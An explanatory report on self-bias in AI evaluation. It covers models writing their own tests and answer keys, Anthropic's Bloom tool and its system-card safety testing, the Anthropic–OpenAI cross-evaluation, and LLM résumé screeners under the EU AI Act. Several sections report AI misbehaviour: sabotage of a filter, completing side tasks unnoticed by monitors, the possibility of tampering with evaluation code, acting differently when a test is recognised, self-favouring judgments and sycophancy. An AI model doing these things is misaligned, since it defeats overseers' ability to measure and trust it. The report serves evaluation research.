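Suppose a model scores 72% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%. Its relative score is 72/60, or 1.20. On the human-written test, it scores 55% and the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.10.

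The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 on the knowledge test. On a test where the reference models average 60%, these figures amount to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Both human-written tests are public, so a model may have seen the questions in training, which is known as contamination. This makes its score on the human-written test too high and its self-bias look too low. Yuan and colleagues checked for contamination with ConStat, a method that predicts a model's score on a public test from its scores on newly generated ones and treats an unexpectedly high score as a sign of contamination. ConStat flagged QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model on MATH, and those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. This evidence is partly circular, because a model that does relatively badly on generated tests for any reason will look contaminated.

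Contamination distorts the figures for individual models but not the two averages. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative scores on any test average 1, whether or not some of them had seen the questions. The average self-bias is therefore their average relative score on their own tests, minus 1.

Human-written answer keys also contain mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports problems in MMLU-Pro's key that later tests had copied unchanged.

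### Wording, choice of subject and wrong keys

A model might do better on its own test because it understands its own wording more easily, because it chooses subjects it is good at, or because the answer key contains the same mistakes it makes. To separate these causes, the researchers had each model supply only one part of a test at a time.

| What the model supplies | Questions | Key | Self-bias, maths | Self-bias, knowledge |
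|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model's rewording of human questions | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject | o3-mini's rewording of the model's questions | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | Original human questions | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Everything | The model's | The model's | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Ideally, human annotators would have reworded and answered the models' questions to produce the figure for choice of subject. That was impractical for so many tests, so the study used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, instead. This model makes mistakes, and the two other OpenAI models in the study may share some of them. The figure for wrong keys doesn't depend on o3-mini, because the human questions already had human answers.

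Yuan and colleagues attribute about 67% of the self-bias in maths and 80% on the knowledge test to errors in the answer key. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the self-bias of the whole test (0.137 against 0.103 in maths). This may be because a model makes more mistakes when it writes a key for someone else's questions than for its own. The mismatch makes the exact percentages uncertain, but errors in the key had by far the largest effect on both tests.

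The paper also proves that, averaged over a group of models, keys written by the models themselves raise scores. A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Let p(y) be the probability that one model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that another does. For two models, the average advantage of a model's own key over the other model's key is:

½ × Σ (p(y) − q(y))²

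This advantage can't be negative, and it grows as the models' answers diverge. Suppose one model answers "12" 90% of the time and "15" 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each matches its own key 82% of the time and the other's key 18% of the time. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the advantage is the same whichever model is right. The result holds only on average, since a model that varies between two answers may match a more consistent model's key more often than its own.

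### Two equal models and a key with 20 mistakes

A made-up example shows how much a faulty key can matter. Two models each truly get 80 of 100 questions right. Model A writes the key and gets 20 answers wrong. When A later takes the test, it repeats its mistake on 14 of those 20 questions, gets 4 right and makes a different mistake on 2. Model B's errors are unrelated to A's, so B gets 80% right both on the questions where the key is correct and on those where it is wrong.

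| Questions | Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key is right (80) | Correct answer, earns a mark | 76 | 64 |
| Key is right (80) | Wrong answer, no mark | 4 | 16 |
| Key is wrong (20) | Correct answer, no mark | 4 | 16 |
| Key is wrong (20) | Same mistake as the key, earns a mark | 14 | 1 |
| Key is wrong (20) | Different mistake, no mark | 2 | 3 |
| All 100 | Published score | 90 | 65 |
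| All 100 | Truly correct | 80 | 80 |

A and B should tie, but the answer key puts A 25 points ahead. A gains 10 points it did not earn, and B loses 15 points it earned, mostly because the program marks some of B's correct answers as wrong.

A tester has to correct the key and keep the 20 faulty questions, because deleting them would not make the test fair. They are the questions A finds hard, so on the other 80, A scores 95% and B scores 80%.

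Shared errors would narrow the gap, and Kim and colleagues found that real models share many. Suppose B repeats the key's mistake on 10 of the 20 faulty questions and correctly answers 8 of the other 10, along with 72 of the remaining 80 questions. B still answers 80 questions correctly, but it now scores 82, only 8 points behind A.

The comparison between A and B is now fairer, but both scores are too high, and a better model would score too low. A third model that gets 95 questions right, including 19 of the 20 with a wrong key, would score 76 and come last. *Ask-E* (2026) makes the general point that a test scored against a model's own answers can only evaluate models less capable than that model.

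Some of the same researchers had earlier argued that wrong keys need not affect a ranking. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, introduced BenchMaker, the method that the seven models later used to write their tests. If K is the share of faulty questions, their formula is:

true lead = (observed lead) / (1 − K)

Dividing by 1 − K can't change which model is ahead. The formula also assumes that both models score equally on the faulty questions, but in the example A scores 70% on them and B scores 5%. With K at 0.2, the formula would turn A's false lead of 25 points into a "true" lead of 31. The paper says that the argument holds only if there is no bias, but bias is most likely when a model takes a test whose answer key it wrote.

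### How often the key is wrong

BenchMaker has the generator model check its own answer key. The model reviews each part of a question as it writes, then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses one.

The researchers checked 80 finished questions by hand and found six faulty (7.5%), three with a wrong key and three with no correct option. A judge model caught only three of the six. In the SILENCER experiments, o3-mini rated 88% of the models' keys correct on average, ranging from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ-32B. The key in the made-up example, with 20 mistakes, is therefore slightly less accurate than those of the worst of the seven models.

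A model that checks its own answer key can remove occasional mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake it makes every time, because it repeats the same wrong answer. These consistent mistakes also raise the model's own score, since its wrong answers match the key. Checking may therefore leave fewer errors in the key, but a larger share of them may favour the model that wrote it.

Newer models still have trouble writing sound questions. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote questions for one another, each with a reference answer and a method for checking it. Three outside models had to approve every question. They rejected 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions, 10% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Claude Opus 4.6's, although Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91% of the approved questions it received. In some rejected questions, the working contradicted the submitted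 answer. In others, the model that wrote the question had found a flaw while checking but left the question unchanged. These rates are probably higher than for an ordinary test, because the models were trying to write questions that their opponents would get wrong.

For some subjects, a tester can avoid a model-written key. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models wrote short computer programs and predicted the output of one another's programs. The researchers ran each program to get the correct answer. The model that wrote a question did not need to be able to answer it, and weaker models could reliably rank stronger ones, which avoids the limit described in *Ask-E*.

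Even with a correct answer key, some models wrote questions that suited their own abilities. The prompts encouraged this by telling the models that they were competing and would earn points for their own correct answers. The result therefore shows that models can tilt a test this way, but not that they usually do.

Removing faulty questions may also reduce self-bias in practice, despite the problem in the made-up example. For *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 16,669 model-written questions and kept 14,893 after removing those that seemed ambiguous, wrongly keyed or otherwise faulty. After this filtering, models had only modest advantages on questions written by their own family. On an English computer-science test with eight model families, the results ranged from a 2.6-point advantage for the GPT models to a 9.1-point disadvantage for Claude.

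These differences do not account for how hard each family's questions were. Claude's questions were about 3 points harder than the others for the whole group of models, which explains only part of its deficit. Qwen's were about 4 points harder, and adjusting for that turns its 3-point deficit into a small advantage. Yuan and colleagues' relative scores avoid this problem.

### Combining several generators

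SILENCER tries to cancel out the models' biases by having several of them work on one test:

1. **Pool the topics.** Each generator lists topics and other features that the questions should cover. Every generator then sees all the lists, merges them into one and writes its questions from the merged list.
2. **Swap the wording.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
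3. **Correct the key.** All the generators answer each question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final key.
4. **Weight the tests.** The researchers combine the generators' tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result.

In step 4, all the tests start with equal weight, and a program calculates each generator's average score across them. It then measures how closely the scores on each test correlate with these averages, and makes each test's new weight proportional to its correlation. The new weights change the averages, so the program repeats the calculation until the weights settle. If three tests end up with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a final test of 100 questions takes 45, 40 and 15 from them.

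The researchers also tried basing the weights on each model's accuracy or on a direct estimate of its self-bias, but both tracked the real self-bias less well.

The table shows the effect of adding the steps in turn. "Correlation" is how closely models' scores on the generated test follow their scores on the human-written one. The starting figures for self-bias differ from 0.103 and 0.058 because the reference models in these experiments came from a larger group of 16.

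| Version of the test | Self-bias, maths | Correlation, maths | Self-bias, knowledge | Correlation, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With pooled topics, swapped wording and corrected keys | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Tests also combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Tests combined with SILENCER's weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

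The researchers also tested everyday reasoning and a simpler way of generating questions. Across all these experiments, the average correlation with the human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens, so it cost roughly 30% more to run.

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. Although wrong keys are the main source of self-bias, correcting the keys by itself reduced self-bias in maths only from 0.121 to 0.111. The share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and Gemini's keys became slightly less accurate. One likely reason is that the model that made the mistake still makes the final decision on the key.

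The special weights add little when there are few generators. With three, they raised the correlation with the human test only from 0.909 to 0.912, probably because the program had just three models' scores to calculate each weight from. With seven, they raised it from 0.937 to 0.955. For a tester with access to only three or four models, equal weights are simpler and nearly as good.

Writing more questions is no substitute for using more generators. When the researchers raised the number of questions per subtopic from 50 to 200, self-bias with equal weights stayed at about 0.021. A larger test reduces random error but doesn't change the share of questions that favour a particular model.

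Part of the fall in self-bias follows from how the researchers measure it. In a combination of seven tests, each model wrote only a seventh of the questions, and its rivals have the advantage on the rest. If the generators were also the only reference models, their average self-bias on the combined test would be zero, even if the test was very unfair to some of them, because one model's gain would be another's loss. The researchers used a larger group of reference models, so the result was not automatic here, but the higher correlation with the human-written tests is still better evidence that the method works.

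### When all the generators make the same mistake

SILENCER relies on the generators having different weaknesses. A subject that none of them proposes will still be missing after their topic lists are merged. If they all give the same wrong answer, the model correcting the key will receive only more arguments for its own mistake, and rewording the question won't fix it.

This would not show up as self-bias among the generators, because they would all gain equally. Models outside the group would lose marks for giving the correct answer. A comparison with a human-written test might reveal the problem, but people often use generated tests because no suitable human-written one exists. In that case SILENCER uses the combined test itself as the standard for setting the weights.

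The method can work against a generator that is right. Suppose six of seven models make the same mistake about probability and the seventh does not. When the seventh model reviews its correct key, it is given six contradicting answers, each with reasoning. If it keeps its key, its test will agree less with the others and may receive less weight.

In at least one specialist field, models often make the same mistakes. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As with judges, choosing generators from different companies may not help much.

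Human checkers can catch these mistakes, but they need to see a random sample of the questions on which the generators agree, as well as the questions on which they disagree. A tester who saves money by sending only the disagreements will miss every mistake that all the generators share.

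## Claude models in Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to write, run and grade many of the safety tests for new Claude models, and it publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it does so. The tests check for behaviour such as flattery, deception or sabotage. Because there is no simple answer key for such behaviour, the results depend heavily on what the generator tries and what the judge counts as bad.

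### From a description to a score

With Bloom, the tool Anthropic released in December 2025, a researcher describes a behaviour in a settings file called a seed, chooses the models that will do the work and can add example conversations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the rest of the process into four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples, then writes a fuller account of the behaviour and why it matters. Later stages reuse this account, partly so that the models doing the testing don't refuse to take part.
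2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each specifies a situation, a simulated user and the instructions that the tested model will receive.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the tested model. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
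4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

The main figure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Because of this cut-off, a slightly lenient judge can change the rate a lot. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations score 8 or more and another 20 score exactly 7, for an elicitation rate of 30%. A judge that scored every conversation one point lower would report 10%.

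Researchers use Anthropic's related tool, Petri, for exploration. They supply scenarios, and Petri checks the resulting conversations for many kinds of worrying behaviour. Bloom can then measure how often one of those behaviours occurs.

The models that write and run the scenarios affect the result before judging begins. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to write political questions, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the other models did, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. They also tested a Claude model instructed to become increasingly peppy. This model scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when other models ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A tested model can therefore pass because the model running the scenario failed to provoke the behaviour, and no judge can correct for that.

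### Checking the judge against people

To choose a judge, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same items. A value of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Anthropic published these figures, among others:

| Judge model | Correlation with the human scores |
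|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

Opus 4.1 agreed with people most reliably on very low and very high scores, which matter most when a cut-off decides the result. But the test used only 40 conversations, so Opus 4.1's true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.92, and its lead over Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. Its lead over GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the instructions, which Gupta and colleagues had refined by fixing mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made.

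Claude judges were also more consistent. When the researchers had judges score the same conversations five times, the Claude models' scores hardly changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal. Consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

A second check used Claude models instructed to behave oddly, for example by flattering the user. The judge could not see the instructions. Bloom clearly separated these models from ordinary Claude models for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The Claude judge's scores showed this even though it was unflattering to Claude. The check was fairly easy, though, because most of the instructed models behaved very differently from the ordinary ones. It also used only Claude models, so it doesn't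 show that Bloom works equally well on other companies' models.

### A self-preference test run by Claude

One of the four sets of tests that Anthropic released with Bloom measures "self-preferential bias", a model's tendency to knowingly choose options that favour itself when it should be neutral. In a typical scenario, the tested model is given several research abstracts of similar quality, one labelled as its own, and has to pick the best. Claude Opus 4.1 evaluated all 16 models and had access to the identity of the one it was testing. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the bias in 43% of conversations, and most of the GPT models showed it in 53% to 61%.

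These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model choosing at random would pick its own option half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. An earlier Anthropic test, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a baseline because it measured how much a model's choices changed when a label tied one option to that model. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as that test, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. This agreement supports Bloom's ranking of those four models but not its comparison of Claude with GPT.

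The settings also affected the ranking. The researchers measured its stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every version of a test gives the same order and 0 when there is no agreement between the orders. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied how much the testing model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the order of the other three models changed considerably. Anthropic's shorter announcement describes the rankings as largely consistent, but 0.38 is too low for that description.

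Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preference when the researchers let it reason for longer, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. This was because it more often recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose the other options more evenly. Declining is sensible, but it only works when the model can identify which option is its own.

Some models may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. Across the four sets, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly said they suspected they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5's measured self-preference rose slightly when Gupta and colleagues removed its conversations that seemed unrealistic, invalid or recognisable as tests.

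### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that staff used the model extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how the company measures its abilities.

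Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that as models improve and deadlines stay tight, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing safeguards.

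The second reason is partly circular. If the model had tampered with the tests, a lack of evidence from those tests would mean little. But Anthropic had other evidence, including from staff who used the model in their daily work and from outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic also looked for sabotage of its own code. It reran 9,000 past staff requests to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. Separately, it asked models to write a filter that would cost the company money whenever it flagged something. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the filter, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. These results are reassuring about the model's inclinations, though Anthropic concedes that the filter scenario was somewhat contrived. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors,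 which makes a failure to detect sabotage less informative.

A model can distort a test without having hidden goals. If engineers look for bugs mainly when a score is disappointing, they will fix the errors that lower scores and miss many of those that raise them. A model that helps them work faster would speed up this one-sided process. Anthropic did make some corrections that lowered scores. For example, after improving its detection of cheating, it reduced Opus 4.6's published score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

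### Do Claude graders favour Claude?

Anthropic runs an automated audit of new models in which one model probes the tested model in simulated situations and another scores its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored Opus 4.6. To check whether a Claude model might be lenient when scoring other Claude models, Anthropic gave several of them records of an AI agent at work. In some records, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The graders were told that either Claude or another company's model had produced each record, and they scored the agent's safety from 0 to 10. All the records actually came from a model that was not one of the graders.

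Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to records labelled as Claude's, especially when Anthropic reminded them that they were Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from later in 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that model's system card, the difference was again less than 0.2 points, and Sonnet 4.6's difference was between those of Mythos Preview and Haiku 4.5.

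This is a good test of one cause of favouritism. It supports Anthropic's choice of Opus 4.5 over Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and the effect looks small compared with the 0.43 points on a seven-point scale that Chae and colleagues found across ten models. But the test leaves out the effects of style and shared mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't measure whether a grader can identify its own work unprompted.

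A broader measure would compare the judge with people on real conversations:

favouritism = (people's score − judge's score, for Claude) − (people's score − judge's score, for other models)

Higher scores here mean worse behaviour. Suppose people give Claude's conversations an average of 4 and the judge gives them 3, while both give other models' conversations 5. The judge is 1 point more lenient than people towards Claude and no more lenient towards the other models, so it favours Claude by 1 point. This measure would capture the combined effect of labels, style and shared mistakes, as long as the people scoring did not know which model they were reading. Bloom's 40 hand-scored conversations are probably too few to split between Claude and other models.

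### Objections from outside

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the system cards of major models, described Opus 4.6 as "mostly evaluated by Claude". His larger complaint, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that formal tests no longer reveal very much. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic once used to rule out its next danger level for automated AI research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. These employees are well placed to judge because they know the job, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

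Policy commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wants independent evaluators with real authority, including some with access to classified information about biological threats. Using another company's model as the judge would not meet this demand, because Anthropic would still decide what to do about the results.

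After Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, critics raised a different objection, that closely related models may agree only because they share the same assumptions. Opus 4.7, the new model's predecessor, had summarised training records to screen them for worrying behaviour and graded how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful also took part in the automated audit, alongside Mythos Preview.

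Anthropic accepts that scores from Opus 4.7 may reflect that model's biases. It cites the label test as evidence that the effect is not large, but that test can't detect mistakes the models share. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also examined Opus 4.8, which is a better answer to the concern about bias, although they covered fewer scenarios. Anthropic also had a model review a nearly finished draft of the card, but the reviewer, Mythos Preview, was another Claude model. It found the draft mostly accurate and usefully pointed out that none of the tests checked for a model gaming its own training.

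More recent releases show why a good audit score is not enough to judge a model's risk. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported that the model had the best score so far on the automated audit. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 also had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models compared in one set of security tasks. Anthropic kept the overall risk rating at "low".

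Some disputes are about how to interpret a result, and would arise no matter who produced it. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.2 was not doubling the pace of its AI research. Doubling is a threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* argues that Anthropic could not be confident of this conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That estimate was for a later internal model, which weakens the objection. However, the day after the release, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

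Readers can argue about such details only when a company publishes them. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he says Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro names tests without giving their results. Without results, an outsider can't tell how well a grader performed. The amount of criticism Anthropic receives is therefore weak evidence that it relies on its own models more than its rivals rely on theirs.

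### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A helpful-only version of Opus 4 played the user in about 1,250 conversations with each model, based on 250 starting instructions. Opus 4 then scored the conversations, which did not identify the model being tested except in rare cases where it named itself.

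OpenAI's o3 did as well as the Claude models or better on most of these measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. o3's strong result is evidence against a large bias towards Claude in the judge, but the result depended on the method. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 devised its own lines of attack, mostly in short exchanges, and o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

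The test software was a bigger problem than any self-preference in the judge. Anthropic had built the software for Claude, and it passed instructions for using tools as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, almost certainly for this reason.

This kind of mismatch can also make a rival look safer. In a test of whether models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to software that handled tools poorly and did not preserve a model's private reasoning between turns, which probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most. Anthropic had also designed some scenarios around Claude's known faults, so those scenarios may have missed faults specific to OpenAI's models.

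The exchange gave each company's models a tester with no interest in making them look good, though a company may still gain commercially from finding fault with a rival. The companies also shared their results with each other before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. The independent evidence about Claude came from OpenAI's half of the exchange. In Anthropic's half, Claude still did most of the testing and grading.

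Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. It sees more promise in publishing its test materials so that other developers and outside evaluators can use them. Anyone who runs Bloom can choose a judge from another company, but in Anthropic's comparison the OpenAI judges matched human scores less well than the leading Claude judges. An outside evaluator who wants an independent and accurate judge would have to refine the judge's instructions and check it against human scores again.

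## The EU AI Act: a provider declares its own hiring tool compliant

Readers of a system card can decide how far to trust a developer's own tests, but the EU AI Act gives such tests legal weight. The act's list of high-risk systems includes software that filters job applications. For most systems on the list, the provider can put the product on the market based on its own tests and paperwork, and no outside review is required first.

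Suppose a small company builds a résumé screener on a language model from another firm. The screener scores each résumé from 0 to 100 and forwards those that score at least 70 to the employer. To test it, the company has the same language model write 200 résumés, 100 for people who meet a job's requirements and 100 for people who don't. This is quick and uses no real applicants' personal data. The screener decides correctly on 90% of the résumés.

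### Models that choose between résumés

A real experiment, reported in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), suggests what this test could miss. Xu, Li and Jiang collected 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each read the résumés with the opening summary removed and wrote a new summary for each, with a length of 32 to 84 words, a range taken from the human summaries. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one, both based on the same facts about the candidate, and chose the stronger. The two summaries appeared in random order and without the rest of the résumé.

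The simplest measure of the bias is:

bias = (share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary) − (share in which it picks the human one)

GPT-4o picked its own summary 98.8% of the time, a bias of about 98 points. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed no preference for its own summaries.

The models may simply write better summaries, so the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The bias was then 82 points for GPT-4o, 79 for Llama-3.3-70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3. A bias of 82 points means GPT-4o would pick its own summary 91% of the time over one that scores equally on these features.

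Such features are a rough stand-in for quality, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries. Even where people preferred the human-written summary, the three models tested this way chose their own. In the first version of the study, Xu and colleagues caution that this result rests on only 30 pairs, and people cannot have preferred the human summary in all of them.

The study also never had a model choose between a human summary and one by a different model, so the figures don't show how much of the bias is a preference for the model's own text and how much is a preference for AI-written text in general. The general preference probably accounts for much of it. When the choice was between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3's adjusted bias was only 15.5 points against Llama and 12 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. With human judgements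 as the benchmark, no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models share a preference for model-written text. Either preference puts an applicant who wrote a résumé without AI at a disadvantage.

Many applicants use AI only to polish what they have written. When the researchers had the models do that, the bias against the original human text was generally smaller, but it still exceeded 90 points for some models.

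To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated a shortlist. They entered five candidates twice each, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the model that was judging, and had that model choose four of the ten entries for interview. Depending on the occupation, candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. It would probably be smaller in real hiring, where applicants also differ in their qualifications and the wording of a summary matters less.

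The researchers tried two remedies:

| Judge | Bias before | Told to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text | Majority vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add and greatly reduced Llama's bias, but it left most of the bias in the other two. The vote seems more effective than it is because the two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had little preference either way. Even two judges choosing at random would have cut GPT-4o's figure from 82 to 41. They would also have made the panel worse at recognising a good summary, so an employer should check that a panel's accuracy has not fallen along with its bias.

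These models are now old, and newer ones may respond to résumés differently. But all eight recent models that ranked medical answers placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, so a provider has no good reason to assume the problem has gone away.

### Why the company's test would miss it

Every résumé in the company's test is in the model's own style. If the model gives that style extra points, all 200 résumés get them, and the company sets its pass mark of 70 for text that includes the bonus. Applicants who write their own résumés don't receive it. In this invented example, half of each group of 200 applicants is qualified:

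| Résumés | Qualified applicants passed | Unqualified applicants passed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's test, written by the model | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Real résumés written with the same model | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Real résumés written by hand | 65 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 81% |

The screener rejects 35% of qualified applicants with handwritten résumés, compared with 10% of other qualified applicants. Yet its overall accuracy falls by only nine points, because it also rejects more unqualified people. To reveal the problem, the company would therefore have to add some real résumés to the test and report the results for the two kinds of résumé separately.

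The answer key has the same weakness as the model-written keys in maths tests. If the model that wrote it misunderstands what a job requires, the screener can earn marks for making the same mistake.

### What the company must test and document

The act regulates the screener as a high-risk system, and the company is its provider even though another firm made the language model. That firm has separate duties if its model counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, the company must test the screener before selling it and ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The company must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance that suit this purpose, but it chooses them itself. If it decided that 85% of decisions should be correct, a result of 90% is a pass. Testing in real-world conditions, which would expose the screener to résumés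 that people wrote, is optional.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the company must state the accuracy in the instructions it gives to employers. Here it would state 90%.

*Article 17* requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for keeping the product within the law. These include procedures for examining, testing and validating the screener. Small and medium-sized companies can do some of this in a simplified way, an option that only the very smallest companies had before the 2026 amendments.

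The company records its results in the technical documentation. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data used for testing
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, and why they are appropriate
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

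The requirement to report accuracy by group could reveal the problem if the company treated people who write their own résumés as a group. A company worried about discrimination is more likely to compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones. Because the model wrote all 200 test résumés, those comparisons could show no difference in accuracy.

### Whether anyone has to ask who wrote the test

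None of these provisions requires the provider to state who wrote the test items, supplied the answer key or graded the results, and none forbids using the tested model for all three tasks. The person who signs a test report takes responsibility for it but may have had no part in writing the test.

The act's rules on data come closer. activeMind.legal's *Article 10* requires suitable management of testing data, including its origin and labelling, and the 2026 amendments left that paragraph unchanged. The company should therefore know, and be able to explain, that its test résumés came from the model. Annex IV, which covers what the company must write down, is less explicit. It asks for the provenance and labelling of training data, but only for the "main characteristics" of testing data. A company could accurately write "200 synthetic résumés, balanced by sex, age and experience" without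 mentioning that the screener's own model wrote them, though a careful company would count that as a main characteristic.

Testing data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides on the standards that will support Article 10. The company's legal position is weakest here, because résumés from a single model do not represent applicants who write their own, and a regulator who knew about self-preference could reasonably say so. But a company unaware of self-preference could honestly believe that a good mix of jobs and ages made the data representative enough.

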